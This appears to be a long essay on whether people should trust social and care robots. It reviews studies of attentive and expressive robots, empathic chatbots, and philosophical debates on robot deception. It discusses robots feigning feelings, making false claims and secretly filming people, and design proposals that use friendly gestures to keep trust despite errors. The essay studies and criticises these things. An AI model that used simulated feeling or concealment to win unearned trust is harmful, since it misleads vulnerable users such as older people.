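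That record supports trust only in the robot's competence with lunch. If the daughter also puts it in charge of her mother's heart pills, her trust is unearned, even if the robot happens to manage them well. People trust too much in this way partly because a robot's manner can suggest abilities it lacks. A son who ignores the carer's notes because he dislikes machines makes the opposite mistake and trusts the robot less than it has earned.

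Evidence can also go out of date. After a software update, the kitchen robot may no longer behave as it did during the 54 lunches.

### The character and the product

Sweeney argues that trust in a social robot must rest on an independent judgement of the product. Among people, friendly and cooperative behaviour inspires trust because it is usually a sign of a cooperative attitude. Designers copy this behaviour in robots, but a robot has no such attitude. Anyone who trusts a robot because they take its friendliness as a sign of a cooperative attitude is therefore mistaken.

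Sweeney thinks that most people don't make this mistake. In her view, a social robot is a manufactured product overlaid with a fictional character, which the user creates in response to how the robot looks and acts. Someone might name their Paro seal Snowy, talk to it and grow fond of it while knowing that Snowy is a fiction. People can switch between seeing the product and seeing the character, much as we can cry at a film without believing that anyone has been hurt.

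Suppose Snowy's owner reads that Paros record private conversations and sell them to a marketing company. (This is an imagined case, and Sweeney doesn't accuse the real maker of anything.) Snowy behaves as affectionately as ever, but her owner should stop trusting her. A human swindler may give himself away because he is under strain, but a robot feels no strain while it passes on what it hears.

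The example is convincing about affection but less so about behaviour in general, because how a robot responds to a cold plate is partly a test of the product.

Sweeney's standard has two other weaknesses. First, she counts a product as reliable if it serves its advertised purpose and doesn't secretly do anything else. A company could try to meet that standard by disclosing on page 19 of its terms that it sells recordings, but its customers would be no safer. Second, her account requires users who can go back to seeing the robot as a product. A Paro owner with advanced dementia may not be able to do this, in which case someone else has to judge the product for them.

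Baier suggests that a trusting relationship is morally decent if it could survive each side knowing what the other relies on to keep it going. Snowy's owner could pass this test, since she already knows that the affection is a fiction and enjoys it anyway. A company would fail if it counted on a customer to keep paying because she believed the robot would miss her. Baier warns that applying the test can itself damage healthy trust, so she would save it for cases where some distrust already exists.

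*Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025) is more pessimistic than Sweeney. It describes trust without trustworthiness, in which people develop something like interpersonal trust in a robot that lacks what it would need to be either trustworthy or untrustworthy. It concludes that, at least for now, we should not trust social robots, because they may do harm for which nobody is clearly responsible.

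That is reasonable advice about interpersonal trust, but the daughter can still rely on a robot with a good record. The advice may also be hard to follow. Baier notes that we can trust without being aware of it. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust*, which draws on interviews, predicts that people will go on thinking about machines in terms of trust whatever philosophers recommend.

### Trusting the people behind the robot

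Baier worried that her test looked at only two parties at a time, although trust in one person depends on trust in many others. In *The Social Triad Model*, Cameron, Collins and colleagues (2023) add the deployer, whom the user sees as responsible for the robot, to the usual pair of user and robot. They argue that apparent trust or distrust in a robot may actually be trust or distrust in its deployer.

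The researchers' main evidence comes from trying to run the same experiment in three places. Participants had to guide a robot arm over narrow tubes so it could pull out bolts. University volunteers saw little risk in this. At a manufacturing firm with no union, workers feared that management would use poor scores to decide who to make redundant. They agreed to take part after the researchers held workshops with them and promised that the firm would see only combined results. At an aerospace firm already in dispute with its union over automation, workers dismissed any assurance of independence, and the study never began.

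The robot and the task were the same throughout. The workplaces differed in many other ways, and Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has formally tested their model. Still, the aerospace workers can't have been reacting to how the robot treated them, because they never got to use it.

Cameron and colleagues also asked 11 volunteers aged 18 to 30 to build Lego models of robots giving care. At first, the participants imagined robots that would keep embarrassing secrets and not judge a messy house. When the researchers asked them to reverse the tone of their stories, one realised that a manager might exploit information the robot held. These volunteers can't speak for people who need care, but the woman in the kitchen faces the same risk, because she depends on the company to protect her secrets.

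She may also be wrong about who the deployer is. In the factories, workers thought of their employer as the deployer, although the researchers owned and programmed the robot. If her daughter bought the robot, the woman may think of it as her daughter's and give it the trust her daughter has earned over a lifetime, even though the company that stores the recordings hasn't earned that trust.

Llorca Albareda, Liedo and Martínez-López (2025), in *Trusting the (un)trustworthy?*, propose judging care robots as members of a team. They distinguish rational, motivational and intimate trust. Robots can be trustworthy at the rational level and, in a thin sense, the motivational level, but people can't have intimate relationships with them. Because some care, especially for highly dependent people, requires intimacy, they recommend "sociotechnical trust" in teams of humans and robots.

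A team can be much less dependable than its best member. As an invented example, suppose the robot notices 90% of the missed lunches that need a visit, its call gets through 95% of the time, and the daughter answers and comes round 70% of the time. If these chances are independent, someone comes for about 60% of those lunches (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.70). A robot that noticed every one of them would raise this only to about 67%, while a neighbour who stepped in half the time when the daughter couldn't would raise it to about 73%. A family that looked only at the robot's 90% would trust the arrangement more than it had earned.

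### Who answers for the robot

Ryan's most serious objection is that only agents who can answer for what they do can be trustworthy. When we trust someone, we expect them to do what they ought to, and we can properly blame them if they don't. A robot can't understand the commitment or take the blame, so on this view no record of good behaviour could make it trustworthy. Ryan adds that calling a robot trustworthy lets its makers avoid responsibility.

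One reply is to loosen the definition of trustworthiness. *Beyond the algorithm* discusses an account by Kelp and Simion, who treat trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. An artificial agent's obligations come from what its designers meant it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. Goodwill makes an agent more trustworthy but isn't necessary. This avoids the problem of blame but creates another for companion robots. A robot that was designed to keep people talking, and has always done so, could count as trustworthy even if it kept someone talking while their soup went cold.

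A better reply is that the people behind the robot can take responsibility for it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats talk of trusting AI as a metaphor for trusting those who design or use it. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design* similarly allows that calling a technology trustworthy can indirectly refer to the people and processes that produced it. This reply concedes most of Ryan's point, and he already accepts that we can trust organisations. The daughter can then rely on the robot's competence and look to the company for honesty and goodwill.

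Some writers doubt that makers can always take responsibility, because a system that learns may do things they neither foresaw nor controlled. Ryan answers that a car maker can't escape responsibility for a crash by saying that the car made its own decision. This argument is persuasive for a company that chose to sell the robot and profits from it, but it is harder to apply when the company, the care home and the family each set some of the robot's goals, since each can blame the others.

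Kropf sees an advantage in handing responsibility for a task to a robot, because the person no longer carries the burden of it and can't be blamed if it goes undone. But he grants that a robot can't justify its conduct to anyone. If the daughter makes the robot responsible for lunch on those terms, her mother may go hungry and nobody would have to explain why.

The family therefore needs a way to hold someone to account. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) reports three conditions Winikoff set for trusting autonomous systems. People must have some recourse when things go wrong, the system must be able to explain a harmful decision, and someone must have checked that it behaves as it should. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that blame after the event isn't enough, because the consequences of an AI system's mistakes fall on the people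 and organisations around it. It recommends limiting what a system may do without review and making sure people can see and reverse its actions.

The robot can offer soup without asking anybody, because an offer is easy to reverse. A person should approve any change to a dose of heart medicine, because a dose is not easy to reverse once taken. Before the daughter stops ringing at noon, she could find out who at the company will be responsible if the robot misses a week of lunches, and whether anyone will tell her when an update changes what it does.

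## How attention and empathy affect trust

Experiments suggest that people trust a robot more when it seems attentive, even with tasks that its attention does nothing to help. If the robot in the kitchen seems attentive, the woman's daughter may therefore trust it more than its record in the visiting carer's notes justifies.

### The attentive robot dog

In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 80 students, one at a time, search for cubes with a robot dog in an outdoor area 30 metres square. Ten cubes lay among bushes and building materials, and five showed symbols that the student needed to decode a short message ("Good day"). The student and the dog took turns looking for a cube until the student had worked out the message.

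The dog was either competent or incompetent at searching, and either attentive or inattentive. A competent dog kept finding useful cubes, while an incompetent one found a single useful cube and otherwise stopped at useless ones or found nothing. When it was the student's turn, an attentive dog followed close behind. If the cube was useful, the dog did a "happy dance", running and hopping on the spot. If not, it shook its head and then lowered it. An inattentive dog stayed where it was and did not react. Each student met only one of the four combinations, with about 20 students for each.

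The researchers then tested whether students would trust the same dog with a different job. Each student solved nine puzzles from a well-known reasoning test, choosing the missing piece of a pattern from four options. The dog went first and stood beside the answer it recommended. It was right about the first three puzzles, which were easy, and wrong about five of the harder ones. The researchers counted how often students chose the dog's wrong answer on those five. They also used a questionnaire to measure cognitive trust, the belief that a robot is reliable and good at its task.

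Students who had searched with an incompetent, inattentive dog followed fewer of its wrong answers and gave it lower scores on the questionnaire. Students with an equally incompetent but attentive dog trusted it about as much as students whose dog had searched well.

The effect was clearer in students' questionnaire answers than in their behavior. The published test statistics imply that the interaction between competence and attentiveness accounts for about 15% of the variation in questionnaire scores, once the other effects are set aside. It accounts for about 6% for the wrong answers, where the key comparison only just reached the usual threshold for significance. With groups of 20, the lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the groups trusted their dogs equally. Still, attentiveness by itself had a much larger effect on the questionnaire than competence did (about 31%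 against 8%), which is strange because the questions were about reliability and skill.

In interviews afterwards, students described the dogs like this:

| Dog | Expressed high trust in its judgement | Felt close to it or supported by it | Felt they were working together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, attentive | 72% | 81% | 90% |
| Competent, inattentive | 68% | 18% | 50% |
| Incompetent, attentive | 68% | 79% | 75% |
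| Incompetent, inattentive | 30% | 19% | 15% |

Some students who trusted the attentive but incompetent dog took its social skills as a sign that it was advanced in general. Others related to its mistakes. One said, "It was like me, I also do not get it right all the time." Both reactions are understandable, but neither is a good reason to accept the dog's answer to a puzzle.

The bond also sounds stronger in the interviews than in the questionnaire results. On a seven-point scale of affective trust, which covers closeness and the sense that a robot is supportive, attentive robot dogs averaged 3.5 and inattentive ones 2.4, both below the middle of the scale.

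### Attention or displayed emotion

A researcher hidden inside the building controlled the robot dog, so the experiment shows how people respond to apparent attention, not whether a robot can pay attention by itself.

The attentive dog also did two things: it kept track of the student, and it showed joy or disappointment at what the student found. Either could have produced the trust, but only keeping track is attention. Separating the two effects would require two other dogs. One would follow the student and then avoid the places the student had already searched, without dancing. The other would dance every few minutes, whatever the student had found. If people trusted the dancing dog just as much, the original result would have little to do with attention.

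The students also knew that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes, which gave them a reason to excuse it. Nothing important depended on their answers, and Manor and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently if mistakes had real consequences.

### Trusting a robot that is wrong

The students' trust in the attentive dog's answers was unearned if trust must rest on accurate evidence, because following someone around a yard doesn't show that a dog can complete a pattern. Finding cubes isn't much evidence of that either, and students who had worked with competent dogs followed wrong answers just as readily as those who had worked with attentive ones. The students with the incompetent, inattentive dog were the most suitably cautious, though probably not because they had judged its skill at puzzles.

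All the students with an incompetent dog saw it fail. Those whose dog also ignored them concluded that they shouldn't trust it, but most of those whose dog kept them company did not. The dog's attentiveness seems to have kept them from treating its failures as a warning, which should worry the woman's family. If the kitchen robot misses half her lunches but turns to greet her whenever she comes in, she may go on trusting it with her pills.

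Manor and colleagues see the same effect as an opportunity. They suggest that a robot arm in a warehouse could keep a worker's trust despite occasional errors by leaning towards the worker and gesturing cheerfully. They think this would be especially valuable while a robot is still learning. The gestures may be harmless if the errors are minor and becoming rarer, but otherwise they encourage the worker to rely on the arm more than its record justifies.

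Earlier experiments by members of the same team looked at attention and competence separately. In one, a robot resembling a desk lamp gazed and leaned towards people as they described their plans for the future, and this raised their cognitive trust. They knew nothing about the robot's competence, so it is not very surprising that they judged it by its manner. In the experiment with the dog, however, people still judged the robot by its manner after seeing it perform badly. Competence doesn't seem to affect affective trust in the same way. In another of the team's experiments, a robot's competence raised only cognitive trust.

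### An expressive robot that makes mistakes

In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) tested how people react when the humanoid robot Pepper makes mistakes, and whether Pepper's expressiveness matters. Their results give much less reason to hope that a good manner can make up for poor performance.

In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory. Half met an expressive Pepper robot that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening. The other half met a Pepper that followed the same script but kept still. A hidden operator ran both versions.

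Each man had three interactions with the robot Pepper. Each began with a four-minute chat about a topic such as travel, music or superpowers. The man then imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three items, and Pepper argued for a different one. After that, he ranked five paintings, listened to Pepper's critique and could change his ranking. In the first two interactions, Pepper's remarks made sense. In the third, it interrupted him, asked him to repeat himself, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with illogical arguments.

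The researchers scored Pepper's influence by how often the men changed a decision to match its suggestion. According to Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*, the score fell from 0.25 to 0.10 after the errors, and the men's trust fell too.

Despite its title, *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pepper's errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive. Drexel University also describes a sharp drop in trust for both versions. George Mason University, where one of the researchers works, reports that trust in the expressive version fell faster and more dramatically. The safest conclusion is that being expressive did not protect Pepper, but whether it made the damage worse is less certain.

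The clearest differences were in how the men responded to the errors. A forehead sensor measured oxygen levels in the front of the brain. When the expressive Pepper made errors, activity rose in one region that monitors uncertainty and broken expectations, and in another that people use to work out what someone intends. Activity in the two regions was also more closely coordinated. None of this happened with the motionless Pepper. The researchers infer that people treated the expressive robot's errors as bad manners and the motionless robot's as technical faults.

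Ayaz and colleagues also measured oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in bonding, in the men's saliva. Oxytocin rose when the robot made errors. Among men who met the expressive Pepper, those with higher oxytocin during the errors trusted the robot less and took less of its advice. The researchers therefore think the rise in oxytocin reflected suspicion rather than affection.

Rather little evidence supports this explanation, attractive though it is. The researchers describe the chain from brain activity to oxytocin, trust and influence as exploratory. With about 25 men in each group, a link can easily appear in one group and not the other by chance. All the participants were young men, and the sensor couldn't reach the deeper brain regions that also handle social information. One of the researchers has a small stake in the company that makes the sensors. The errors also always came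 in the last interaction, when the men may have been tired or bored. Topoglu and colleagues report that a check with varied order gave small support in the same direction.

### Why the dog kept people's trust and Pepper lost it

Attentiveness seems to have protected people's trust in the dog despite its incompetence, but expressiveness did nothing to protect their trust in Pepper. One possible reason is that Pepper's errors were failures of attention. A robot that interrupts someone is plainly not listening, even if it nods and makes eye contact. The dog failed to find cubes, but its reactions always suited what the student had just found, so nothing it did contradicted its display of interest.

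If this is right, a friendly manner may help the kitchen robot keep the woman's trust after some mistakes but not others. She may forgive it for dropping a spoon, but she is less likely to forgive it for asking warmly how she enjoyed her lunch just after she told it she couldn't face eating.

Timing could also explain the difference. Pepper behaved well twice before it went wrong, whereas the incompetent dog performed poorly from the start. Manor and colleagues cite an experiment by Desai and colleagues in which trust dropped more when a reliable robot became unreliable than when a robot failed consistently. People may also have excused the dog because it was still learning. Nobody has yet tested these explanations against each other, which would require studying both kinds of failure in the same robot.

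### Earlier experiments with gestures and words

Robohub's *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016) describes a master's project on robot assistants such as the humanoid BERT2. The project suggested that people would be more satisfied working with an expressive, communicative assistant, and would be likely to trust it more, even if it made mistakes. It also suggested that some people might lie to a robot to avoid hurting its feelings.

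In the same year, Birnbaum and colleagues published *What Robots Can Teach Us about Intimacy*, in which people told a small, non-humanoid robot about a personal event. The robot either responded supportively, through gestures and text, or did not. People who got a supportive response behaved more warmly towards the robot and were more willing to have it as a companion in stressful situations. In a second experiment, they also felt better about themselves during a later stressful task. This is evidence that responsiveness comforts people, but not necessarily that they trust the robot to do anything.

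*The Effect of Robot Attentional Behaviors on User Perceptions and Behaviors* (Johanson, Ahn and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of simpler behaviours. Nao, a small humanoid robot, played a receptionist, and 181 people, mostly students, each spent about three minutes checking in with it for an imaginary doctor's appointment. One version of Nao leaned forward about 20 degrees whenever the person spoke. Another said, "I'm a little nervous about this task," and told people that it sometimes forgot things too. A third had a voice that rose and fell by 15%, and a fourth did none of this.

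People looked at the robot that leaned towards them for 79% of the interaction, at the one that talked about itself for 76%, and at the neutral one for 69%. Two-thirds of those who met the leaning robot leaned towards it, compared with 18% of those who met the neutral one. But people did not rate any version as significantly more attentive or empathic than the others, and the trial did not measure trust.

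Leaning forward got people to pay attention to the robot but didn't persuade them that it was paying attention to them. They may have been right, since the robot leaned whenever it heard anyone talking. Most participants had never met a robot before, though, and the excitement of a first meeting may have pushed all the ratings up. Johanson and colleagues point out that participants had no other version of the robot to compare theirs with.

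The confession about forgetting seems to have worked mainly as a joke. Nearly half the people who got that version laughed, compared with about a fifth in each of the other groups.

In a later experiment by the same Auckland group, 100 people watched videos online of a robot nurse with a patient who was tired and sleeping badly. Depending on the video, the nurse made empathic statements, nodded, did both, or did neither. The statements raised viewers' ratings of the robot's empathy and their trust in it, while nodding had no significant effect on either. However, the viewers were judging a robot that was caring for someone else, and they had nothing at stake.

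Ratings of empathy can also reflect little more than a good impression. The group had the robot that replaced Nao tell 91 people about influenza. Three jokes, including one about catching a computer virus, made the robot seem more empathic, although a robot can tell such jokes without understanding anything about how a sick person feels.

Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Help Me?*, found that children trusted a robot more if it asked them for help. When the request was emotional, they also felt closer to the robot than if it had only told them about its emotion. Asking for help is little evidence of competence, and a robot has no emotional needs for a child to meet. If older people respond the same way, a company could make its companion robot seem more trustworthy by having it ask for reassurance.

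### When people know the words come from a machine

People who know they are talking to a machine may find its sympathy pleasant and still think it is fake. In *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots*, Seitz asked 355 people to imagine a chest pain that spread to their arms and got worse when they breathed or moved, and then to describe it to a chatbot. Every version asked the same questions and gave the same assessment, that the cause was most probably muscular tension. One version added nothing, and each of the others added three or four messages of a particular kind.

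The first two columns of figures below show how each kind of message changed warmth and authenticity compared with the plain chatbot. The next two show the estimated effects of those changes on people's willingness to trust the chatbot. Seitz found that each extra point of warmth went with 0.36 points more trust, and each extra point of authenticity with 0.28 points more, so each estimate is the change multiplied by the matching amount.

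| Kind of message | Change in warmth | Change in authenticity | Trust gained through warmth | Trust lost through authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling with the person ("I can empathize well with your situation now") | +0.68 | −1.02 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Feeling for the person ("I am sorry to hear that") | +0.71 | −0.90 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Offering help ("I will give my best to help you") | +0.56 | −0.54 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

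The gains and losses nearly cancel out, and Seitz found that none of the messages had an overall effect on trust. People seem to have reacted in two opposite ways at once, rather than being indifferent to what the chatbot said.

The chatbot seemed least authentic when it claimed a feeling. Seitz had predicted that an offer of help would not reduce authenticity, because it involves no claim about the chatbot's feelings. The offer did reduce it, but less than "I can empathize" and perhaps slightly less than "I am sorry", although that last difference could be due to chance. In a further experiment, people who believed they were talking to a human did not find the same expressions of feeling inauthentic, so the phrases seem to ring false because a machine says them, not because of their wording.

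The calculation assumes that warmth and authenticity cause trust. Trust may also affect these perceptions, because someone who already trusts a chatbot will probably rate it as warmer and more genuine. Imagining chest pain is also very different from having it, so people with real symptoms may respond differently.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact*, asked people to describe a difficult situation and then gave them a reply written by an AI system or another person. They also varied who people believed had written it. AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI.

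*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. AI wrote all the replies, but people who were told that a human had written them found them more empathic and supportive. Within that group, those who suspected that the human had used AI gave lower ratings.

The label mattered most for replies that emphasised shared feeling and care, and less for those that mainly showed understanding. This makes sense because a person can check whether the writer understood her by comparing the reply with what she said. To judge whether the writer shares her sadness, she has to rely on what she knows about the writer, and if it is a machine, she has good reason to think it doesn't.

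These results give Sparrow and Sparrow some support, because people evidently value sympathy partly for the person they think is behind it. But participants still found some value in the labeled replies. Most of them read only a few messages from a stranger, whereas ElliQ's owners know it is a machine, and some who have lived with it for years say it makes them feel cared for. The effect of knowing it is a machine might shrink as someone gets used to a robot, or grow after she has heard the same phrases many times.

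These experiments on labels measured how heard or supported people felt. Someone could feel less comforted by the kitchen robot after learning where its words come from and still trust it to notice her lunch.

### Useful help and sympathetic words

None of these experiments directly compares a robot that helps without sympathy with one that sympathises without helping. Even in Seitz's study, the chatbot's offer of help was only a sentence, and it gave everyone the same medical information whether or not it had promised to do its best.

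In *What's Best for Customers*, Tojib, Abdi and colleagues (2023) put the humanoid robot Pepper on a university help desk, where it dealt with a student who had been too ill to finish an assignment on time. Pepper either solved the problem completely or made suggestions that the student would have to follow up, and it was either more or less empathic. The more empathic version put its hand on its heart, nodded slowly, spoke in a softer voice, and said it could understand how the student felt. Its eyes also turned blue to show sadness.

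When the robot Pepper fully solved the problem, its empathy made no significant difference to how useful people found it or how much they liked the experience. When it offered only a partial solution, people who met the more empathic version found it more useful and had a better experience. Both results held for 55 people who met the robot in person and for 395 who watched a video of it online.

It makes sense that someone who got what she came for doesn't much mind whether the robot looked sad. The result for partial solutions is less reassuring. People thought Pepper was more useful when its eyes turned blue to show empathy, though its suggestions were equally good either way. This resembles the result with the robot dog, and it suggests that sympathy can keep people from noticing how little help they got.

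Tojib and colleagues did not measure trust, though. Their less empathic robot also began by saying it was sorry to hear about the student's illness, so they were comparing a little sympathy with a lot of it. People also go to a help desk with a specific problem. Someone who is lonely may not have a problem that a robot can solve completely, and sympathy might matter more to her.

Schaich Borg and Read (2024) argue in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* that "empathy" covers many different capacities, and that an AI system's purpose determines which of them it needs. They illustrate this with three medical uses, each of which needs a different set. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether the woman's robot is empathic enough in general. It hardly needs empathy to give her a pill at eight o'clock. It needs cognitive empathy to realise that "I'm fine" may not be true when her plate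 is full. If she wants someone to share her grief for her husband, she may want affective empathy, and in that case a robot without feelings is the wrong thing to offer her.

This is good advice for designers, but people don't limit their trust to the use that a robot's empathic abilities suit. The students believed a dog's answers to puzzles partly because it had kept them company, and a woman might trust her robot with her heart medicine because it spoke kindly about her husband. A designer who makes a robot more expressive than its job requires may therefore lead people to trust it with jobs it does badly.

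Researchers could test how much helpful acts and sympathetic words each contribute to trust by placing four versions of the same robot in people's homes. The first would notice missed meals and offer to warm them up without expressing sympathy. The second would express sympathy but do nothing about the food. The third would do both, and the fourth would give only a fixed reminder at noon. After a few weeks, the researchers could secretly make the helpful versions less reliable, with a person standing by to make sure everyone still ate.

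The experiment would mainly need to measure how quickly people noticed the change and stopped relying on the robot. If those with the sympathetic version took longer, its kind words would be making their trust less accurate, even if they had enjoyed them. The experiment would also have to last long enough for the novelty to wear off. Participants in Johanson and colleagues' trial had three minutes with Nao, and even the men who met Pepper spent only an afternoon with it.

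## When a display of feeling deceives

Kind words can make people trust a robot more, but that doesn't mean people believe them. Step 3 of the sceptical argument is only that a robot's display of caring invites a false belief, which people can reject. To show that the robot hasn't earned their trust, a sceptic must also show that people accept this belief and trust the robot because of it.

### From the display to the belief

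Suppose the woman in the kitchen mentions her stomach ache, and her robot lowers its voice and says it has been worried about her. So far this is only a display. She may respond before she thinks about it, perhaps by feeling a little less alone. She may then come to believe that the robot really was worried. She may also act on this belief, for example by confiding in the robot, or by not ringing her daughter because she thinks somebody is already keeping an eye on her.

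People often respond to a robot's display of feeling without believing that it feels anything. TRT World describes Christal White, a 42-year-old Texan who had begun to find Jibo, her foot-tall talking robot, annoying because it interrupted her conference calls. Then Jibo announced that its servers would be shutting down. "My heart broke," she said, comparing Jibo to an irritating dog she realised she had loved all along. She could feel this without believing that Jibo minded the shutdown.

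So if the woman is deceived, it happens when she comes to believe something untrue. Some writers think deception happens earlier. *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2020) quotes Wallach and Allen, who think that techniques for making robots detect social gestures and respond with humanlike cues are arguably all forms of deception. By that standard, a robot would deceive even by nodding at an empty chair. It seems more accurate to say that a robot using these techniques is likely to deceive people, which is roughly what step 3 claims.

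The worried voice can also mislead her about what the robot can do. Even if she knows it feels nothing, she may conclude that it understands stomach aches and will notice if hers gets worse. Sharkey and Sharkey treat this as a separate risk, and it may be the more dangerous one.

### Whether deception needs a deceiver

A manufacturer can say that it only wanted its robot to be pleasant company and never meant to fool anybody. Under some definitions, the robot would then not count as deceptive. Carson roughly defines deception as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. Sorell and Draper also require that the robot's design mislead people into thinking it is a real human or animal. By their standard, the robot seal Paro deceives hardly anyone, because its makers wanted it to comfort people, not to pass for a live seal.

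Sharkey and Sharkey think we should look instead at the person who holds the false belief. If she believes a robot has emotions and cares about her, she is deceived, whatever anyone intended. They follow Bok, who holds that lying requires an intention but deception doesn't, since someone can pass on false information in good faith. They also give examples of unintended deception. Birds avoid the edible viceroy butterfly because it has the markings of the inedible monarch. Some people with dementia believe an ordinary baby doll is a real baby, and try to feed it or give up their own bed for it.

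The butterfly has its markings because they fooled birds over many generations, so the deception is no accident even though nobody planned it, whereas the doll's design did not depend on fooling people with dementia. A companion robot could resemble either. If a company tries out several phrases and keeps whichever leads to the longest conversations, "I was worried about you" may survive because people believe it, even if nobody at the company wanted them to. That seems close enough to the butterfly to count as deception. If a lonely man decides that his vacuum cleaner loves him, it is more natural to say that he has made a mistake. Sharkey and Sharkey are probably right that deception doesn't require intention, but it does seem to require more than a false belief.

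Their definition is so broad that they can't treat all deception as wrong, so they judge each case by its likely effects on individuals and society. A show robot at a science fair, for example, may deceive a few people harmlessly. Sorell and Draper look instead at whether the deceiver is manipulating people for its own ends. Sparrow took a stricter view in 2002, arguing that an imaginary relationship with a robot violates a duty to see the world as it is. This argument is hard to apply to someone with advanced dementia, who can't have a duty to do what she is no longer able to do.

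Sharkey and Sharkey fear, among other harms, that older people will neglect human relationships, worry about the robot, tell it secrets and follow bad advice. They also fear that relatives will visit less because they think the robot is meeting the person's need for company. In that case, a daughter may be deceived even though her mother is not, and the mother sees less of her. Much of this is still conjecture. Sharkey and Sharkey say openly that their claims about children are conjecture, because no ethics committee would let researchers leave babies with robots to study the effects.

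### Authentic feeling and appropriate feeling

Sherry Turkle, a professor at MIT, objects to simulated feeling itself. In the London Review of Books (2006), she describes a woman in a nursing home outside Boston whose son had broken off contact with her. The woman sat with Paro and came to believe that the robot was depressed too. She told it, "Yes, you're sad, aren't you," according to Turkle's fuller account in Edge's *What Is Your Dangerous Idea?* (2006). Turkle says the woman felt understood because robots like Paro, which she calls "relational artifacts", press "Darwinian" buttons in people, and she thinks they do so without any intelligence or consciousness. *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (Turkle, 2007) warns of a "crisis in authenticity", in which people behave as though they no longer care whether an emotion is genuine.

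Turkle told TRT World that "simulated thinking might be thinking, but simulated feeling is never feeling." This is plausible, and nearly everyone in the debate accepts it for present robots, but it doesn't show that anyone is deceived, because a person can enjoy a simulation while knowing that it is one. The woman with Paro is a better example for Turkle, since she seems to have taken comfort from a false belief.

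Discover's *The Turkle Test* replies that robots could do a lot of good in hospices as long as patients know they are robots. It points out that nursing-home animals do residents measurable good without understanding anything either. This is a fair point about comfort, but it assumes that patients can take in what they have been told. It also overlooks that a robot can claim to understand what a patient says about a son, which a dog never does.

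Some of Turkle's worry would remain even if nobody were deceived. The Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023) reports a lecture in which she said that people had come to enjoy "companionship without the demands of friendship". Someone who knows what her robot is could still lose patience with friends who need things from her. This is a reason to worry about companion robots, but it doesn't support step 3.

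Turkle also tells of children who thought museum visitors wouldn't really need to know if a robot replaced the live turtle in an exhibition. She found this unsettling and asked when we do need to know whether something is alive. One answer is that we need to know whenever knowing would change what we do. A visitor glancing at a turtle would do nothing differently, but a woman deciding whether to spend the evening consoling a robot seal probably would.

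Mark Coeckelbergh, in *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2011), divides the charge of deception into three claims: that emotional robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are unreal, and that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not. He answers that present robots can't intend anything, and that their designers usually want people to accept the robots, not to hurt anyone. He also doesn't see why it should matter that an emotion is artificial if people enjoy the exchange, since we happily respond to characters in films. He adds that we can doubt whether human emotions express a true inner self, and that some Eastern traditions reject the idea.

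Coeckelbergh proposes that we ask for *appropriate* emotional responses instead of authentic ones. No one can list these in advance, so people and robots would have to learn what suits each social situation. This standard would rule out a robot that says "I care about you" to an empty chair at three o'clock. But Jan Worrell's ElliQ claimed on arrival that it had been worried about going to the wrong house, which is an appropriate thing for a guest to say but wasn't true. Appropriateness therefore can't replace honesty, and a display that suits the occasion is more likely to convince people. Coeckelbergh advises designers who want people to trust their robots to avoid provoking accusations of deception for now, though he thinks our values may change.

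### Three kinds of robot deception

In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the robot deceives people about. In external state deception, the robot misrepresents the outside world, for instance by telling the woman that her daughter rang when she didn't. In superficial state deception, it suggests that it has a feeling or ability it lacks, as when it says it was worried. In hidden state deception, it conceals an ability it has. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) illustrate this last kind in *Knowledge Isn't Power* with a robot that turns its painted eyes away but keeps watching through a camera in the side of its head.

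Danaher regards a robot's lies about the outside world as no different from human lies, and hidden abilities as the worst case, a form of betrayal. He worries much less about displays of feeling. On his behaviourist view, a display needn't be deceptive if the robot produces it consistently and in the right contexts. But consistency can't make ElliQ's remark about the wrong house honest, because we know the robot was switched off. Berzuk and colleagues add that someone who overestimates a robot may trust it too much, so a false display can be harmful even if it conceals nothing.

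Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, tested how the public judges these three kinds. They recruited 507 people online, gave each one short story, and analysed the answers of 498. The robot that feigned pain worked in a home goods store. While helping an employee, Anita, carry a couch, it said it would be "really sore tomorrow", so Anita told it to stop and asked another worker to help.

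| What the robot did | Kind of deception | Average approval (−100 to +100) | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's that her dead husband would be home soon | External | +23 | 62 | 55% |
| Said it would be sore after carrying a couch | Superficial | −39 | 60 | 55% |
| Secretly filmed a guest while cleaning a rented house | Hidden | −75 | 78 | 73% |

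People condemned the secret filming most. They found the feigned soreness about as deceptive as the lie about the husband, but on average they disapproved of the feigned soreness and approved of the lie. So deceptiveness alone can't explain what they condemned. When the researchers asked how people would justify the robot's behaviour, 58% of those who read about the lie gave one of the common reasons, such as sparing the widow pain. Only 27% did so for the feigned soreness, and nearly all of them said the robot was trying to bond with its colleagues. Almost as many (23%) said nothing could justify it.

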